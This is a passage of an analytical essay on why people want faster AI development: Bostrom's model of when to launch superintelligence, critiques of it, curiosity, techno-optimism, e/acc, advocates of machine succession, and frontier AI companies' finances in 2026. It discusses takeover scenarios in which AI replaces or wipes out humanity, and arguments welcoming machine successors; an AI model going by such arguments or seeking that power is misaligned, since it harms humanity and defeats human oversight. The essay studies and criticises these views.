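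The best time to wait before launching AI is longest when safety research reduces the risk at a moderate speed. For someone with 40 years left to live and a starting risk of 50%, a risk that falls by 90% a year justifies a wait of only 1.7 years, because it soon becomes small. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, it is best to launch immediately, because waiting reduces it so little. Two people who both hope to live to see AI cure ageing, and who agree that AI is dangerous today, may therefore disagree about a pause because one of them thinks safety research is making almost no progress. That person may be the one who wants to launch sooner, if they have never considered a total ban.

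The assumption of a constant 2.5% annual death rate is weak. It does give people an average of 40 more years, but most people die late in life. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. If m₀ is 0.75%, the rule gives a threshold of 6% and a wait of about 20 years. The correct wait would be somewhat shorter, since the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age. But the constant 2.5% rate considerably overstates deaths in the early years of waiting, which biases the results towards speed.

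### Discounting, risk aversion and the worst-off

Bostrom then adds three features of real preferences. The figures in the next table come from the forum edition of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and are for a starting risk of 50% and 40 years of life left. Each column includes the changes from the columns to its left.

| Yearly fall in risk | Basic model | Future years discounted at 3% | Life after launch twice as good | Some risk aversion |
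|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | never launch | launch now | launch now |
| 1% | launch now | 29.1 years | launch now | 4.4 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.6 years |

Discounting means caring less about a year of life the further off it is. At 3% a year, the 1,400 years of life after a successful launch are worth only about 33 years to someone deciding today, and the 40 years they would have without a launch are worth about 18. The highest risk of catastrophe at which launching now is better than never launching then drops from 97% to about 44%. So only people who value a year of life in 3300 as highly as next year would accept a near-certain catastrophe, and few people live as if they do.

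Discounting can also favor an earlier launch. If life after launch would be much better as well as longer, an impatient person wants the improvement sooner. Impatience can therefore make one person cautious and another hasty, depending on whether they look forward mainly to more years or to better ones.

Risk aversion here means that each extra year of life is worth less to a person than the one before. Few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately. Bostrom uses a standard utility function in which the value of x years is proportional to x to the power 0.74, an exponent within the range that health economists have estimated. Doubling a life then makes it about 1.67 times as valuable, and a 50% chance of that is worth less than the life one already has. Risk aversion lengthens the waits, but only slightly when safety research is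 quick. If the risk falls by 10% a year, even the cautious person in the last column launches at a risk of about 21%.

All four versions in the table give nearly the same launch date when safety research is fast. When it makes 1% progress a year, the dates range from today to 29 years from now. The model therefore offers little guidance to anyone with this motive who is unsure how fast the risk is falling, and the speed of safety research is very hard to measure.

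Giving priority to the worst-off usually favours launching sooner. Old and sick people have less time to wait for better odds, and poor or miserable people have less to lose. Bostrom argues that this also holds for poor countries, whose people are younger on average but still have fewer years left than people in rich countries. One version of the priority view, which he calls the "full cup" view, favours delay. It holds that dying before about seventy is a misfortune and that living far beyond that age adds little. Young people then have the strongest claim, because a failed launch might deprive them of the normal lifespan that the old have already had. Bostrom rejects this view. He thinks extra years after seventy look unappealing because they now tend to bring illness and loneliness, which he expects AI medicine to change.

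### Speed first, then a short pause

In the model so far, safety research is equally productive at all times. Bostrom thinks it will be most productive just after developers have a system they could deploy but haven't yet, because researchers can then study that system and use it to help with their work. In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. Once AGI can be deployed, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for 0.3 years, then 25% a year for one year, 5% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that.

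If the risk today is 50%, the best plan in this scenario is to pause for 1.3 years once AGI is possible and launch at a risk of about 20%. Bostrom also considers a case where the decision-maker can shorten the five years of development before that point. She should then skip them entirely and still pause for 1.3 years, an approach Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". She would launch five years earlier than under the first plan, at a risk of about 26%. She accepts the extra six percentage points because the skipped years would have reduced the risk only slightly, and many people would have died during them.

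He also models tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. Very dangerous systems therefore tend to fail repeatedly, although the tests can't reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% one. The best plan for developers in this model is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and hold it back if it keeps failing. Someone who follows this reasoning and wants AI in time to save their own life should therefore accept delay after a run of bad results.

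The argument for speed depends on the burst of progress near the end, and Bostrom's rates for it are assumptions, though he has plausible reasons for them. If the hardest problems need decades of thought, or if nobody can safely hold a nearly finished system while researchers study it, hurrying through the early years gives up more than he allows for. The argument also depends on the pause actually happening. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading developer using its lead to work on safety, but he observes that the present leaders are only a few months ahead. The pause in this scenario lasts more than a year, so supporters of his plan could easily get the speed without the pause.

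He lists many ways attempts to pause could backfire, such as secret programmes or a temporary halt that becomes permanent, and says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### Adding people who do not exist yet

Bostrom's earlier work put safety ahead of speed. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he argued on the impersonal view that a civilisation spread across the stars could contain so many lives that every delay in reaching it is an enormous loss, but that extinction would be a much greater one. He calculated that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. He did not withdraw this argument in 2026, but considered the interests of people already alive instead.

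For humanity as a whole, m₀ in the timing rule is the yearly chance that something other than AI ends civilisation, rather than the rate at which individuals die. If that chance is one in 10,000, m₁ is zero, and the risk from AI again starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, humanity should wait about 60 years, until the risk is around 0.1%. The person with 40 years left would launch half a century earlier, even if they agreed with every factual assumption about AI behind the longer wait. If the yearly chance of another threat ending civilisation were 1%, humanity should wait only about 17 years.

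Longer life is also a much better reason to accept risk than money is. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones considers how long a planner should run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. As Bostrom summarises it, the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. If a second car or a third house adds little to a good life, the planner should not risk everyone's life for it. When Jones assumes that AI also lowers death rates, the total risk worth taking becomes much larger. An investor who expects only money from AI should therefore tolerate less danger than a patient who expects a cure, at least if both would die in a catastrophe.

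In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström attacks Bostrom's change of perspective. He writes that Bostrom is one of the thinkers who most influenced his views on AI, and that the paper shocked him. He sees the statement that the analysis covers only people now alive as a "deniability clause". He thinks readers will conclude that AI should come quickly, and that Bostrom can then say he was only following one perspective to its conclusion. Häggström holds him responsible for publishing that analysis now and leaving the impersonal one for later, even though there may not be time for it. This objection is to what Bostrom chose to study, and would not make his calculation wrong.

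Häggström also objects to the calculation itself. Bostrom counts years of life and their quality, but most people want other things too. Häggström says that if you asked an average person what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, they would find the question absurd and wouldn't even answer 1%. He thinks overriding such preferences would be unusually dangerous paternalism, and he would want a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone launches superintelligence.

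The AI researcher Jan Kulveit made a similar point in a comment on the forum edition. He wrote that people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. A person-affecting view can count these wishes because the people who hold them exist now. Counting them can sharply lower the risk a person would accept. Suppose a woman regards the end of humanity as a loss equal to another 1,400 years of her own life. Her risk threshold for launching now rather than never falls from 97% to about 49%. If humanity's survival matters ten times as much to her, the threshold is about 9%. These figures assume humanity would otherwise survive, and the threshold would be higher if she feared some other catastrophe.

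Bostrom replied that he did not regard the person-affecting view as correct, or as the view he would endorse all things considered. He thought it might be one part of a more complicated ethics, and that it was useful to study the parts separately. He agreed that concern for one's children favours a longer wait, but expected this to be roughly cancelled out by concern for one's parents, which favours a shorter one. He accepted that the wish for humanity to survive would need a separate analysis. He answered the complaint that the patient has no say in his surgery by saying that one can work out the trade-offs without deciding who should choose.

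The commenters disagreed about how much people care about humanity's survival, which is partly a factual question. One pointed to nuclear waste rules that look centuries ahead, and was sure that almost any politician would call universal infertility a catastrophe even if everyone alive stayed happy. Another cited falling birth rates, weak action on climate change, and a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people, when asked in the most straightforward way, did not find human extinction uniquely bad. Neither side's evidence is very good. Rising emissions may show only that people find it hard to act together, and people can have few children and still want humanity to go on. But Häggström and Kulveit do not need to prove that people care deeply about the next million years, because even a modest concern for the future undermines the high thresholds, as the woman in the example shows.

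### What the motive predicts by age and health

If people want AI mainly for its benefits to their own lives, those with the least time left should be in the greatest hurry. Bostrom expects earlier dates to suit people who are old, sick, poor or unhappy. The difference between young and old should be even greater than the waiting times above imply. Those times assume a constant death rate, which gives someone with 60 years left a 1.7% chance of dying each year. But healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries already have the 0.07% rate that Bostrom expects from superintelligence. For them m₀ equals m₁, so the threshold is zero. Another year's delay barely reduces their chance of survival, so they should favour waiting until either their own death rate rises or the risk is very small. A healthy 25-year-old who demands AI next year probably has some other motive, or expects AI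 to make life much better as well as longer.

Several things can hide this pattern. Bostrom notes that groups may have different beliefs about how dangerous AI is, that an old woman may want to wait for the sake of a beloved grandchild, and that people may say what sounds respectable. Someone may also want glory or profit from AI. Häggström, who is 58, writes that Amodei's choices affect Häggström's chances of reaching 65. He clearly wants to go on living, and wants AI development to stop because he thinks it may kill him. To predict when someone who wants a long life would prefer transformative AI to arrive, an observer therefore also needs to know how likely that person thinks a catastrophe is and whether they expect the medicine to work.

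People who want AI in order to live longer should become more patient as other treatments improve, whereas better treatments should make no difference to people who want to win a race. Suppose researchers became confident that ordinary medicine would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years. Bostrom calculates that waiting 50 years for AI would then carry the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years does now, so most people alive could wait for a much safer launch and still have a good chance of living to see it. If a longevity enthusiast campaigned just as hard for speed after such a breakthrough, longevity was probably not his motive.

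The age and health of decision-makers could also affect policy. Bostrom warns that if the people who control the launch are never very old or very sick, each new group may have its own reasons to wait, and they could delay AI indefinitely. He thinks competition would probably prevent this unless a single developer or an international body were in charge. Healthy fifty-year-olds would also be deciding for patients who cannot wait, a conflict of interest that debates about a pause seldom mention.

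Bostrom derives these predictions from his model and does not test them against polls. The closest evidence he cites is a study by Tsevat and colleagues (1998) of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health, and their surrogate decision-makers underestimated how reluctant they were to lose time. Patients who were still alive a year later would give up even less. These results suggest that many very old people still care about living longer, so they could well want AI's benefits within their lifetimes. But the researchers did not ask about AI, and patients who are unwilling to give up more than a month of their own lives might also be unwilling to risk their grandchildren's lives.

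A proper test of this motive would ask people their age, how healthy they are, when they want transformative AI to arrive, how likely they think a catastrophe is, and whether they expect AI to cure ageing. If the motive matters, old and sick people should want AI sooner than young and healthy people with the same beliefs. It would be better still to ask the same people before and after a serious diagnosis, because a diagnosis shortens their life expectancy without changing what they know about AI. If they wanted AI sooner after the diagnosis, that would be good evidence that the hope of survival had changed their preference.

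## Curiosity, progress and machine successors as ends in themselves

Some people would work for faster AI even if they expected to gain nothing from it. A scientist may want to find out how intelligence works. An investor or engineer may think humanity has a duty to advance its technology. A few people hope that machines will one day take over from humanity. Someone can have all of these motives and also make money from AI, but each motive predicts a different reaction to evidence that AI is dangerous.

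### The pull of discovery

Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb, gave the best-known description of curiosity overriding caution. At a 1954 hearing on his security clearance, which dealt partly with his views on the hydrogen bomb, he said that when scientists see something "technically sweet" they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after they succeed. In 1949 a committee he chaired had advised against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, partly on moral grounds. In 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a design that was elegant and would work, and Oppenheimer's resistance faded, although the weapon was no less destructive than before.

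Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI, used to paraphrase Oppenheimer to explain why he continued his work. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015) describes him telling Nick Bostrom that he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people, but that he carried on because the prospect of discovery was too sweet. He had stopped paraphrasing Oppenheimer by May 2023, when he left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the *New York Times* that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't (Fortune, 2023).

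That excuse has little to do with curiosity, since someone who had done the same work for money could use it too. It is also weaker for Hinton than for most of his successors. Robert Wright, who interviewed him in 1983, remembers him as an enthusiastic advocate of a "maverick" research programme (extract from *The God Test*, Fortune, 2026). When few people believe in an approach, one persistent scientist may bring it forward by years. Thousands of people now work on neural networks, so a single researcher's curiosity probably makes much less difference to the date. Wright also doubts that even Hinton saw in 1983 where the approach would lead, so Hinton had no clear danger to weigh against his curiosity then.

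Hinton thinks the same motive still drives researchers, and he told Fortune that they follow problems that interest them while company owners are after short-term profits. Scientists have some reason to exaggerate their curiosity, because it sounds better than ambition or money. Hinton's admission in 2015 is more believable than most, since it made him look reckless. Curiosity makes people want to work on the problem now, but it doesn't imply that they want transformative AI to arrive by any particular date. Some of them might be disappointed if another team solved it next year.

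### Progress as a duty

Marc Andreessen published his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023, four months after the essay in which he sorted AI's critics into bootleggers and Baptists. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) describes most of the manifesto's 5,221 words as an expression of faith in technology and dislike of regulation. Andreessen believes that free markets lift people out of poverty and that a "techno-capital machine" of markets and innovation spirals upward forever. Fortune (2023) points out that he omits hundreds of years of market crashes.

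Marc Andreessen argues that slowing AI down leads to deaths, because AI could prevent many common causes of death. His examples, which TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Netscape founder Marc Andreessen* reproduces, are car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. If somebody prevents an AI from existing and people die whom it would have saved, he calls those deaths "a form of murder".

Few people deny that AI can save lives, but that doesn't mean every slowdown would cause deaths. A columnist at Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine, and 404 Media accused Andreessen of fighting a straw man. This objection is only partly right, because the 2023 pause letter made no exception for models that might help discover drugs. A broad pause could therefore cause deaths even if nobody wanted to slow medicine.

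The columnist's other question, about the lives that AI might end, is harder for Andreessen to answer. Suppose that AI would prevent one death in ten once it arrived. About 62 million people die each year, so a year's delay would lead to 6.2 million more deaths. If the delay also lowered the chance of AI killing all 8.2 billion people by a tenth of a percentage point, it would save 8.2 million lives on average. With these numbers, a delay increases expected deaths overall only if it lowers the risk by less than about 0.08 percentage points. Andreessen's claim that *any* deceleration leads to more deaths is therefore true only if the probability of catastrophe is almost zero or delay does almost nothing to reduce it. He does think the probability is almost zero, and in his June essay he had called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a category error.

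Calling the delay of AI "murder", as Andreessen does, also assumes that preventing a rescue is morally the same as killing. A drug regulator who insists on another year of trials lets patients die whom the drug would have saved. Hardly anyone calls that murder, because the regulator does not intend the deaths and the trials also catch drugs that kill. If Andreessen's standard applied, a developer who released an AI that killed people would be at least as guilty as a legislator who delayed one that would have saved lives.

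### The will of the universe

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, bases the same duty on physics. Lonsdale, in *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, describes Verdon, the movement's founder, as a theoretical physicist who led work on quantum deep learning at Google X and wanted to counter "degrowth and doomer movements". Verdon announced e/acc on Twitter in May 2022 under the name Beff Jezos. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, some of his peers were supportive and others asked what on earth it was.

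He and his fellow posters set out their reasoning that year in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They start from the physicist Jeremy England's work on matter that has energy flowing through it. As they read it, the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter has learned to capture more useful energy and turn it into entropy, which is roughly disorder. The mathematics behind this is a fluctuation theorem, which in its simplest form is

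P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^ΔS,

where ΔS is the entropy a process produces, in units of Boltzmann's constant. A process that produces a lot of entropy is therefore very unlikely to run backwards. But the formula compares a process with its own reverse, and the e/acc argument needs to compare one future with another. Which future comes about also depends on how easily matter can get there. Burning a library would produce plenty of entropy, yet the books can sit on their shelves for centuries. Even a sympathetic blog post, Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, suggests that explaining life and consciousness will take new physics.

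The *Notes* then treat life, evolution and intelligence as increasingly good ways to capture energy, and companies, states and economies as larger organisms that do the same. On this view, capitalism is a form of intelligence because it moves resources to wherever they are useful. Even if the physics were right, it would not favor intelligence in particular. A forest fire turns stored energy into heat much faster than the animals in the forest do, and a nuclear war would do so even faster.

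Verdon and his colleagues oppose regulation partly because of the geneticist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster when its members' fitness varies more. They add that governments have crude models of a chaotic economy and tend to suppress variety to control it. The point about governments is a respectable argument for markets and doesn't depend on biology. Fisher's theorem is weaker support, because selection works through failure. When a start-up goes bankrupt, its competitors learn from the mistake and take its customers, but nobody would be left to learn from an AI developer's mistake that killed everyone.

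The weakest step in the argument is from what nature does to what people ought to do. Supporters of e/acc aim to follow the "will of the universe" towards larger and smarter civilisations. A reader replied beneath the *Notes* with a story about a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer, because the universe wills that the nutrients in her body go to younger living things. The doctor may be right about how nature works, but that doesn't justify letting her die.

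David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that facts never show what anyone ought to do without some premise about what is good. Verdon could add the premise that people ought to help whatever physics favours, but physics also favours decay. He could instead add that more intelligence in the universe is good, which is much more attractive, but then the value of intelligence supports the conclusion and the thermodynamics is hardly needed. If physics makes acceleration inevitable, a movement to promote it is unnecessary, and if people can prevent it, its supporters must show why people shouldn't.

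Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* dismisses e/acc as a "thin philosophical veneer" on the technology industry's old impulses. Verdon has a financial interest, since he founded Extropic, which had raised $14.1 million to build AI hardware based on thermodynamics. But the company is poor evidence of his motives, because a physicist who sincerely saw thermodynamics everywhere might well start one like it.

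### People who would hand over to machines

The *Notes* also differ from Andreessen's argument about saving lives in declaring "no particular allegiance" to biological life. Verdon says he thinks intelligence must move to other materials to reach the stars. An AI that replaced humanity would be a disaster for Andreessen's purposes, because the lives he wants to save are human, but someone who wants machine successors might call it a success.

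The AI researcher Hugo de Garis was writing about this conflict by 1989, when he drafted *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990). "Artilect", short for artificial intellect, is his word for a machine with godlike intelligence. In a 2008 paper, *The Artilect War*, he predicts that humanity will split over whether to build artilects. Cosmists will want to build them, Terrans will want to prevent that, and Cyborgs will want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains.

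De Garis gives the Cosmists some reasons to want artilects: human concerns look petty beside a universe of a trillion trillion stars, and building gods would give non-religious scientists something like a religion. The other arguments he gives them are only reasons to expect artilects, such as human curiosity, the size of the future robot industry and military rivalry between China and the United States. A Terran could accept all of these and conclude that stopping the Cosmists is urgent. The Terrans' main argument is that artilects might come to see people as pests and wipe them out. They also call the Cosmists selfish for risking everyone else's lives along with their own. De Garis expects the Terrans to strike first, before the machines become too clever to defeat, and start a war that kills billions.

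De Garis got his death toll by extending a graph of past wars, which is very weak evidence. The roboticist Hans Moravec had imagined a more peaceful outcome, in which the machines would move into space and leave the Earth alone for some time, as Finney (1997) recounts in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*. De Garis was directing a project to build an artificial brain even though he had predicted that the war over artilects would probably kill his grandchildren. He describes himself as highly ambivalent.

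Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which machines learn by trial and error, is much more cheerful. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that succession to AI or to augmented humans is inevitable, for four reasons:

1. No government or organisation has control of the whole world, and people do not agree on how to run it.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
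3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Patel accepted all four, but two are open to doubt. Countries have agreed to limit some weapons without a world government. And the cleverest people do not usually run human societies, so greater intelligence may not bring power to machines that people own and supervise. Even if Sutton is right that succession will happen, it could come in 2030 or in 2300, so his argument gives no reason to hurry.

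Sutton welcomes machine successors partly because he thinks AI would complete the work people have done for thousands of years to understand their own minds. He also sees a great transition in the universe, from living things that copy themselves without understanding how they work to designed beings that can design others. He thinks people can choose whether to be proud of these beings as their offspring or horrified by them.

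Patel objected that kinship isn't reassuring enough, because Nazis were human too and people would worry about handing power to a generation of them. He wanted to give AI good values, as parents try to do with children. Sutton doubted that there are universal values to teach, said humanity's record was pretty bad, and warned against feeling entitled to control the future. But he also said that change should be voluntary rather than imposed. If most people would refuse to hand over to machines, that principle gives him a reason to wait.

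A person can expect machine successors without welcoming them. MIT Sloan reports that Hinton said of digital minds, "we've got immortality, but it's not for us", and that he regretted having no simple solution to offer.

### One family of ideologies?

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that people who want to speed up AI and people who fear it mostly draw on the same ideas, which they call TESCREAL, after transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Jaiswal (2025) summarises their 2024 paper in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. Gebru and Torres trace these ideas back through transhumanism, the project of radically enhancing human beings, to twentieth-century eugenicists. They find the same preoccupation with intelligence in both, the same discriminatory attitudes, and a shared belief that AGI will bring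 either utopia or doom. They also point to the billionaires who fund these movements. In their view, talk of extinction lets companies present themselves as guardians of humanity while they sell products that harm people now. They would prefer systems with well-defined uses, since nobody can properly test a machine that is supposed to do everything.

In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres says accelerationists and "doomers" imagine much the same future of digital minds and space settlement, and differ mainly on how likely AGI is to kill everybody. This fits Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was keen on the singularity until he began to worry about it in the early 2000s. It fits Sutton less well, because he and Yudkowsky also disagree about which losses would be worth mourning.

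In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan agrees that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share assumptions that an outsider would find strange, but compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who both believe in elections and free speech without sharing an ideology. Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who accepts one of the seven ideas as accepting all of them, although plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists. Brennan also thinks the real disagreement is factual, since people who expect AI to threaten humanity within 30 years will worry about it more than about climate change, whatever their philosophy.

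Gebru and Torres make a good case that these movements helped make AGI a goal and pay for the early work. Their claim that the ideologies drive the race today is harder to establish. If they did, the race would slow considerably if everyone stopped believing in them, but a company with investors and competitors would still have reasons to continue. The ideologies' eugenic ancestry has no bearing on whether advanced AI is dangerous, though it may explain why some people measure a being's worth by its intelligence.

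### Numbers and influence in 2026

It is hard to say how many people hold these views. De Garis used to ask his audiences whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk of being wiped out by them, and the votes usually split somewhere between 60/40 and 40/60. But he doesn't report how many people voted, and people who attend a talk on godlike machines are not typical of the public. Effective accelerationism has no membership list, because anyone could join by adding "e/acc" to their Twitter name.

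On 1 January 2026 Andreessen's firm reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, a podcast episode from 2023. This suggests that the firm still stood by the manifesto, but not that the manifesto was persuading anyone. The firm's political spending probably mattered more. Trump's case for speed that autumn was about winning and didn't appeal to thermodynamics. The successor view had even less visible support at the top of the industry. In their November memo, for example, Altman and Brockman insisted that people stay in control.

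### Who would stop if AI looked dangerous

Curiosity can give way to fear, as it did for Hinton. In 2015 he kept working on AI although he expected governments to misuse it. By 2023 he no longer thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, so the danger seemed close as well as serious. He was also 75 and in a position to leave. A young researcher with a new idea might behave more like Oppenheimer in 1951. But curious people can also switch to a different problem. Finding out how existing neural networks work is very hard, and it is a fascinating puzzle in its own right. A pause in training larger models would take little away from researchers drawn to that puzzle if they could still study the models they had.

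Someone who wants progress in order to save lives should accept delay once the expected deaths from AI exceed the expected deaths from waiting. Andreessen has opposed delay so publicly that he might be slow to admit that this point had been reached. A fair test would be whether he opposed even a short delay to a single system that independent evaluators had found likely to kill people. If he did, saving lives would not explain his position.

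A committed Cosmist already accepts the risk that AI will replace humanity, so evidence for it would not change their mind, but evidence that the successors would be worthless might. Most people who hope for worthy successors would be disappointed by a universe full of machines that felt nothing. The *Notes* dismiss this worry by arguing that conscious intelligences would outcompete unconscious "zombie" ones, but nobody has shown that consciousness gives machines an evolutionary advantage. A sincere believer in machine successors should therefore want to establish whether they would be conscious before handing over any power. Sutton also has reason for caution because machines that took power by force would violate his condition that change be voluntary.

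## Profit, and the fear that a rival will get there first

Few of the people who fund frontier AI hope to hand the world over to machines. Most want to make money from it or to keep a rival from building it first. These motives are easy to confuse because both make a company hurry, but they predict different responses to a binding limit on all AI developers. A company that mainly fears its rivals should welcome such a limit, which would also restrain those rivals, while a company that mainly wants revenue should resist it if it would shrink the market.

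### What the companies stand to win

Anthropic's figures are the most reliable, because it had to publish a prospectus before it sold shares in November 2026. Its revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express's *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026 it was $16.96 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). American rules require an audit of the yearly figures in a prospectus but not of the quarterly ones. Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but most of this was an accounting charge. It had issued notes that convert into shares, and its obligations to the holders grew as the company became more valuable.

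OpenAI is still private, so outsiders depend on leaks and on what its executives disclose. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a reprint of a *Wall Street Journal* report, cites unnamed people who put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below the company's outlook for the quarter. Annualized revenue scales up recent sales to a full year, and each company decides how to calculate it. In September, Axios reported almost $70 billion, also citing unnamed people, but OpenAI's finance chief has since said that the third quarter ended close to $50 billion.

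| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Latest revenue | $16.96 billion in the third quarter (interim figure) | $50 billion a year, annualized (unaudited, unnamed sources) |
| Operating result | Loss of $567 million in the third quarter | Larger losses than Anthropic's, amount not public |
| Cash and similar assets, end of September | $131.8 billion | More than $130 billion, by its own account |
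| Spending commitments | $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing | About $750 billion for computing by 2030 |
| Valuation | About $1.5 trillion at the offer price, counting all potential shares | $1.25 trillion in the latest funding round |
| Share offering | $81.3 billion in November, plus $26 billion sold privately | Possible in 2027 |

Other developers are raising money on a similar scale. SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI company, raised $75 billion in its June share offering, and Meta wants to raise up to $95 billion by selling new shares.

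Some of the spending commitments are not firm. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* puts Anthropic's firm obligations since late 2025 at $417 billion or more, and says the total could nearly double if it included contracts that are cancellable or still being planned. Even the firm obligations equal almost 13 years of revenue at the early 2026 rate. Signing such contracts makes sense only if the company expects sales to grow very quickly.

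### How shares turn into pressure for speed

Customers move quickly to the newest models. Yeni Şafak reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter. If Anthropic released nothing for six months, all its models would be in the older group, which now brings in less than a fifth of its revenue. It wouldn't lose the other four-fifths at once, because many customers left the older models only when Anthropic offered them a better one. The figure explains why a developer fears pausing alone, but it is a poor reason to fear a joint pause, since customers would then have no better model to switch to.

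Anthropic must also pay for computing power whether or not it releases anything. About $69.8 billion of its commitments fall due within a year, slightly more than it would earn in a year at the third quarter's pace. Its cash in September and the money it raised in November would together cover that bill about three times over. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that on the day of the listing Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that new systems are safe, and said the offering had strengthened the company's resolve. The company has enough money to keep that promise through a pause of a few months, but a pause of several years would be much harder to afford.

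Shareholders can't vote Amodei out for pausing, because the seven co-founders together control 50.1% of the vote and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. But they can sell their shares, and a lower share price makes it more expensive to raise money and to hire people who expect shares as part of their pay. At the offer price, investors valued Anthropic at roughly 22 times its annualized revenue, which makes sense only if they expect much more growth. They can also change their minds quickly. In October, some cut their estimate of its value from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week of seeing its financial details, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*.

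This affects employees directly. According to The Tech Portal, staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day, but most existing holders must wait up to 180 days to sell the rest. An engineer with 100,000 shares who sold 10,000 at the opening price of $111.50 would receive $1.1 million. She might have to wait until the following May to sell the other 90,000, worth $10 million at that price. If Anthropic announced a long pause in the meantime and the price fell by a fifth, her remaining shares would lose $2 million in value.

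It is less clear whether that loss would change her mind. She would still have about $9 million and could afford to quit. Large shareholdings may therefore lead people to favour speed until they sell, and make them more independent afterwards. Some employees have ignored the incentive. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, two months before the listing, and said that both it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", according to NPR's *AI CEOs call for industry slowdown*. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested, and giving up that money suggests he believed what he said.

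Other investors have a more direct interest in Anthropic's spending. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought the $26 billion of shares that Anthropic sold privately. All six sell chips or computing services, so they can profit from Anthropic's purchases even if its shares do badly.

### What the companies told investors

A prospectus is useful evidence of a company's motives because investors can sue over misleading statements in it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only together with the rest of the industry. He also concludes that its central business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. This is hard to reconcile with a promise to take as long as necessary, unless Anthropic expects that safety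 won't require a long wait while its rivals go ahead.

Anthropic also warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). That is weak evidence of sincerity, because lawyers like to list every conceivable risk. The wording is more informative. Mowshowitz complains that the company mentions extinction only briefly and plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. Andreessen argues that AI developers exaggerate the danger to make their work sound important. If Anthropic had believed that fear sells shares, it would have had good reason to emphasize the danger here.

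OpenAI's plans to go public provide a similar test. In September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026 and gave safety as a reason, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). A month earlier, his finance chief had told staff that OpenAI would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina (2026), *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). In November Brockman again said the company would be ready in 2027 (Perez (2026), *OpenAI president Greg Brockman says company could be IPO ready in 2027*). So Altman gave up only a chance of listing a few months early. That chance had some value, because investors may not have wanted two enormous AI offerings close together, but OpenAI would lose much more by withholding a successful model.

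### Why OpenAI's founders wanted to beat Google

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had broken their promise to run it as a nonprofit for the benefit of humanity. The case made many of the founders' early emails public, and Google appears in them constantly. Google had bought DeepMind, a London laboratory that was then probably the strongest in the field, in 2014. Musk says in the suit that he argued about AI with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who dismissed his worries and called him a "speciesist" for siding with humans.

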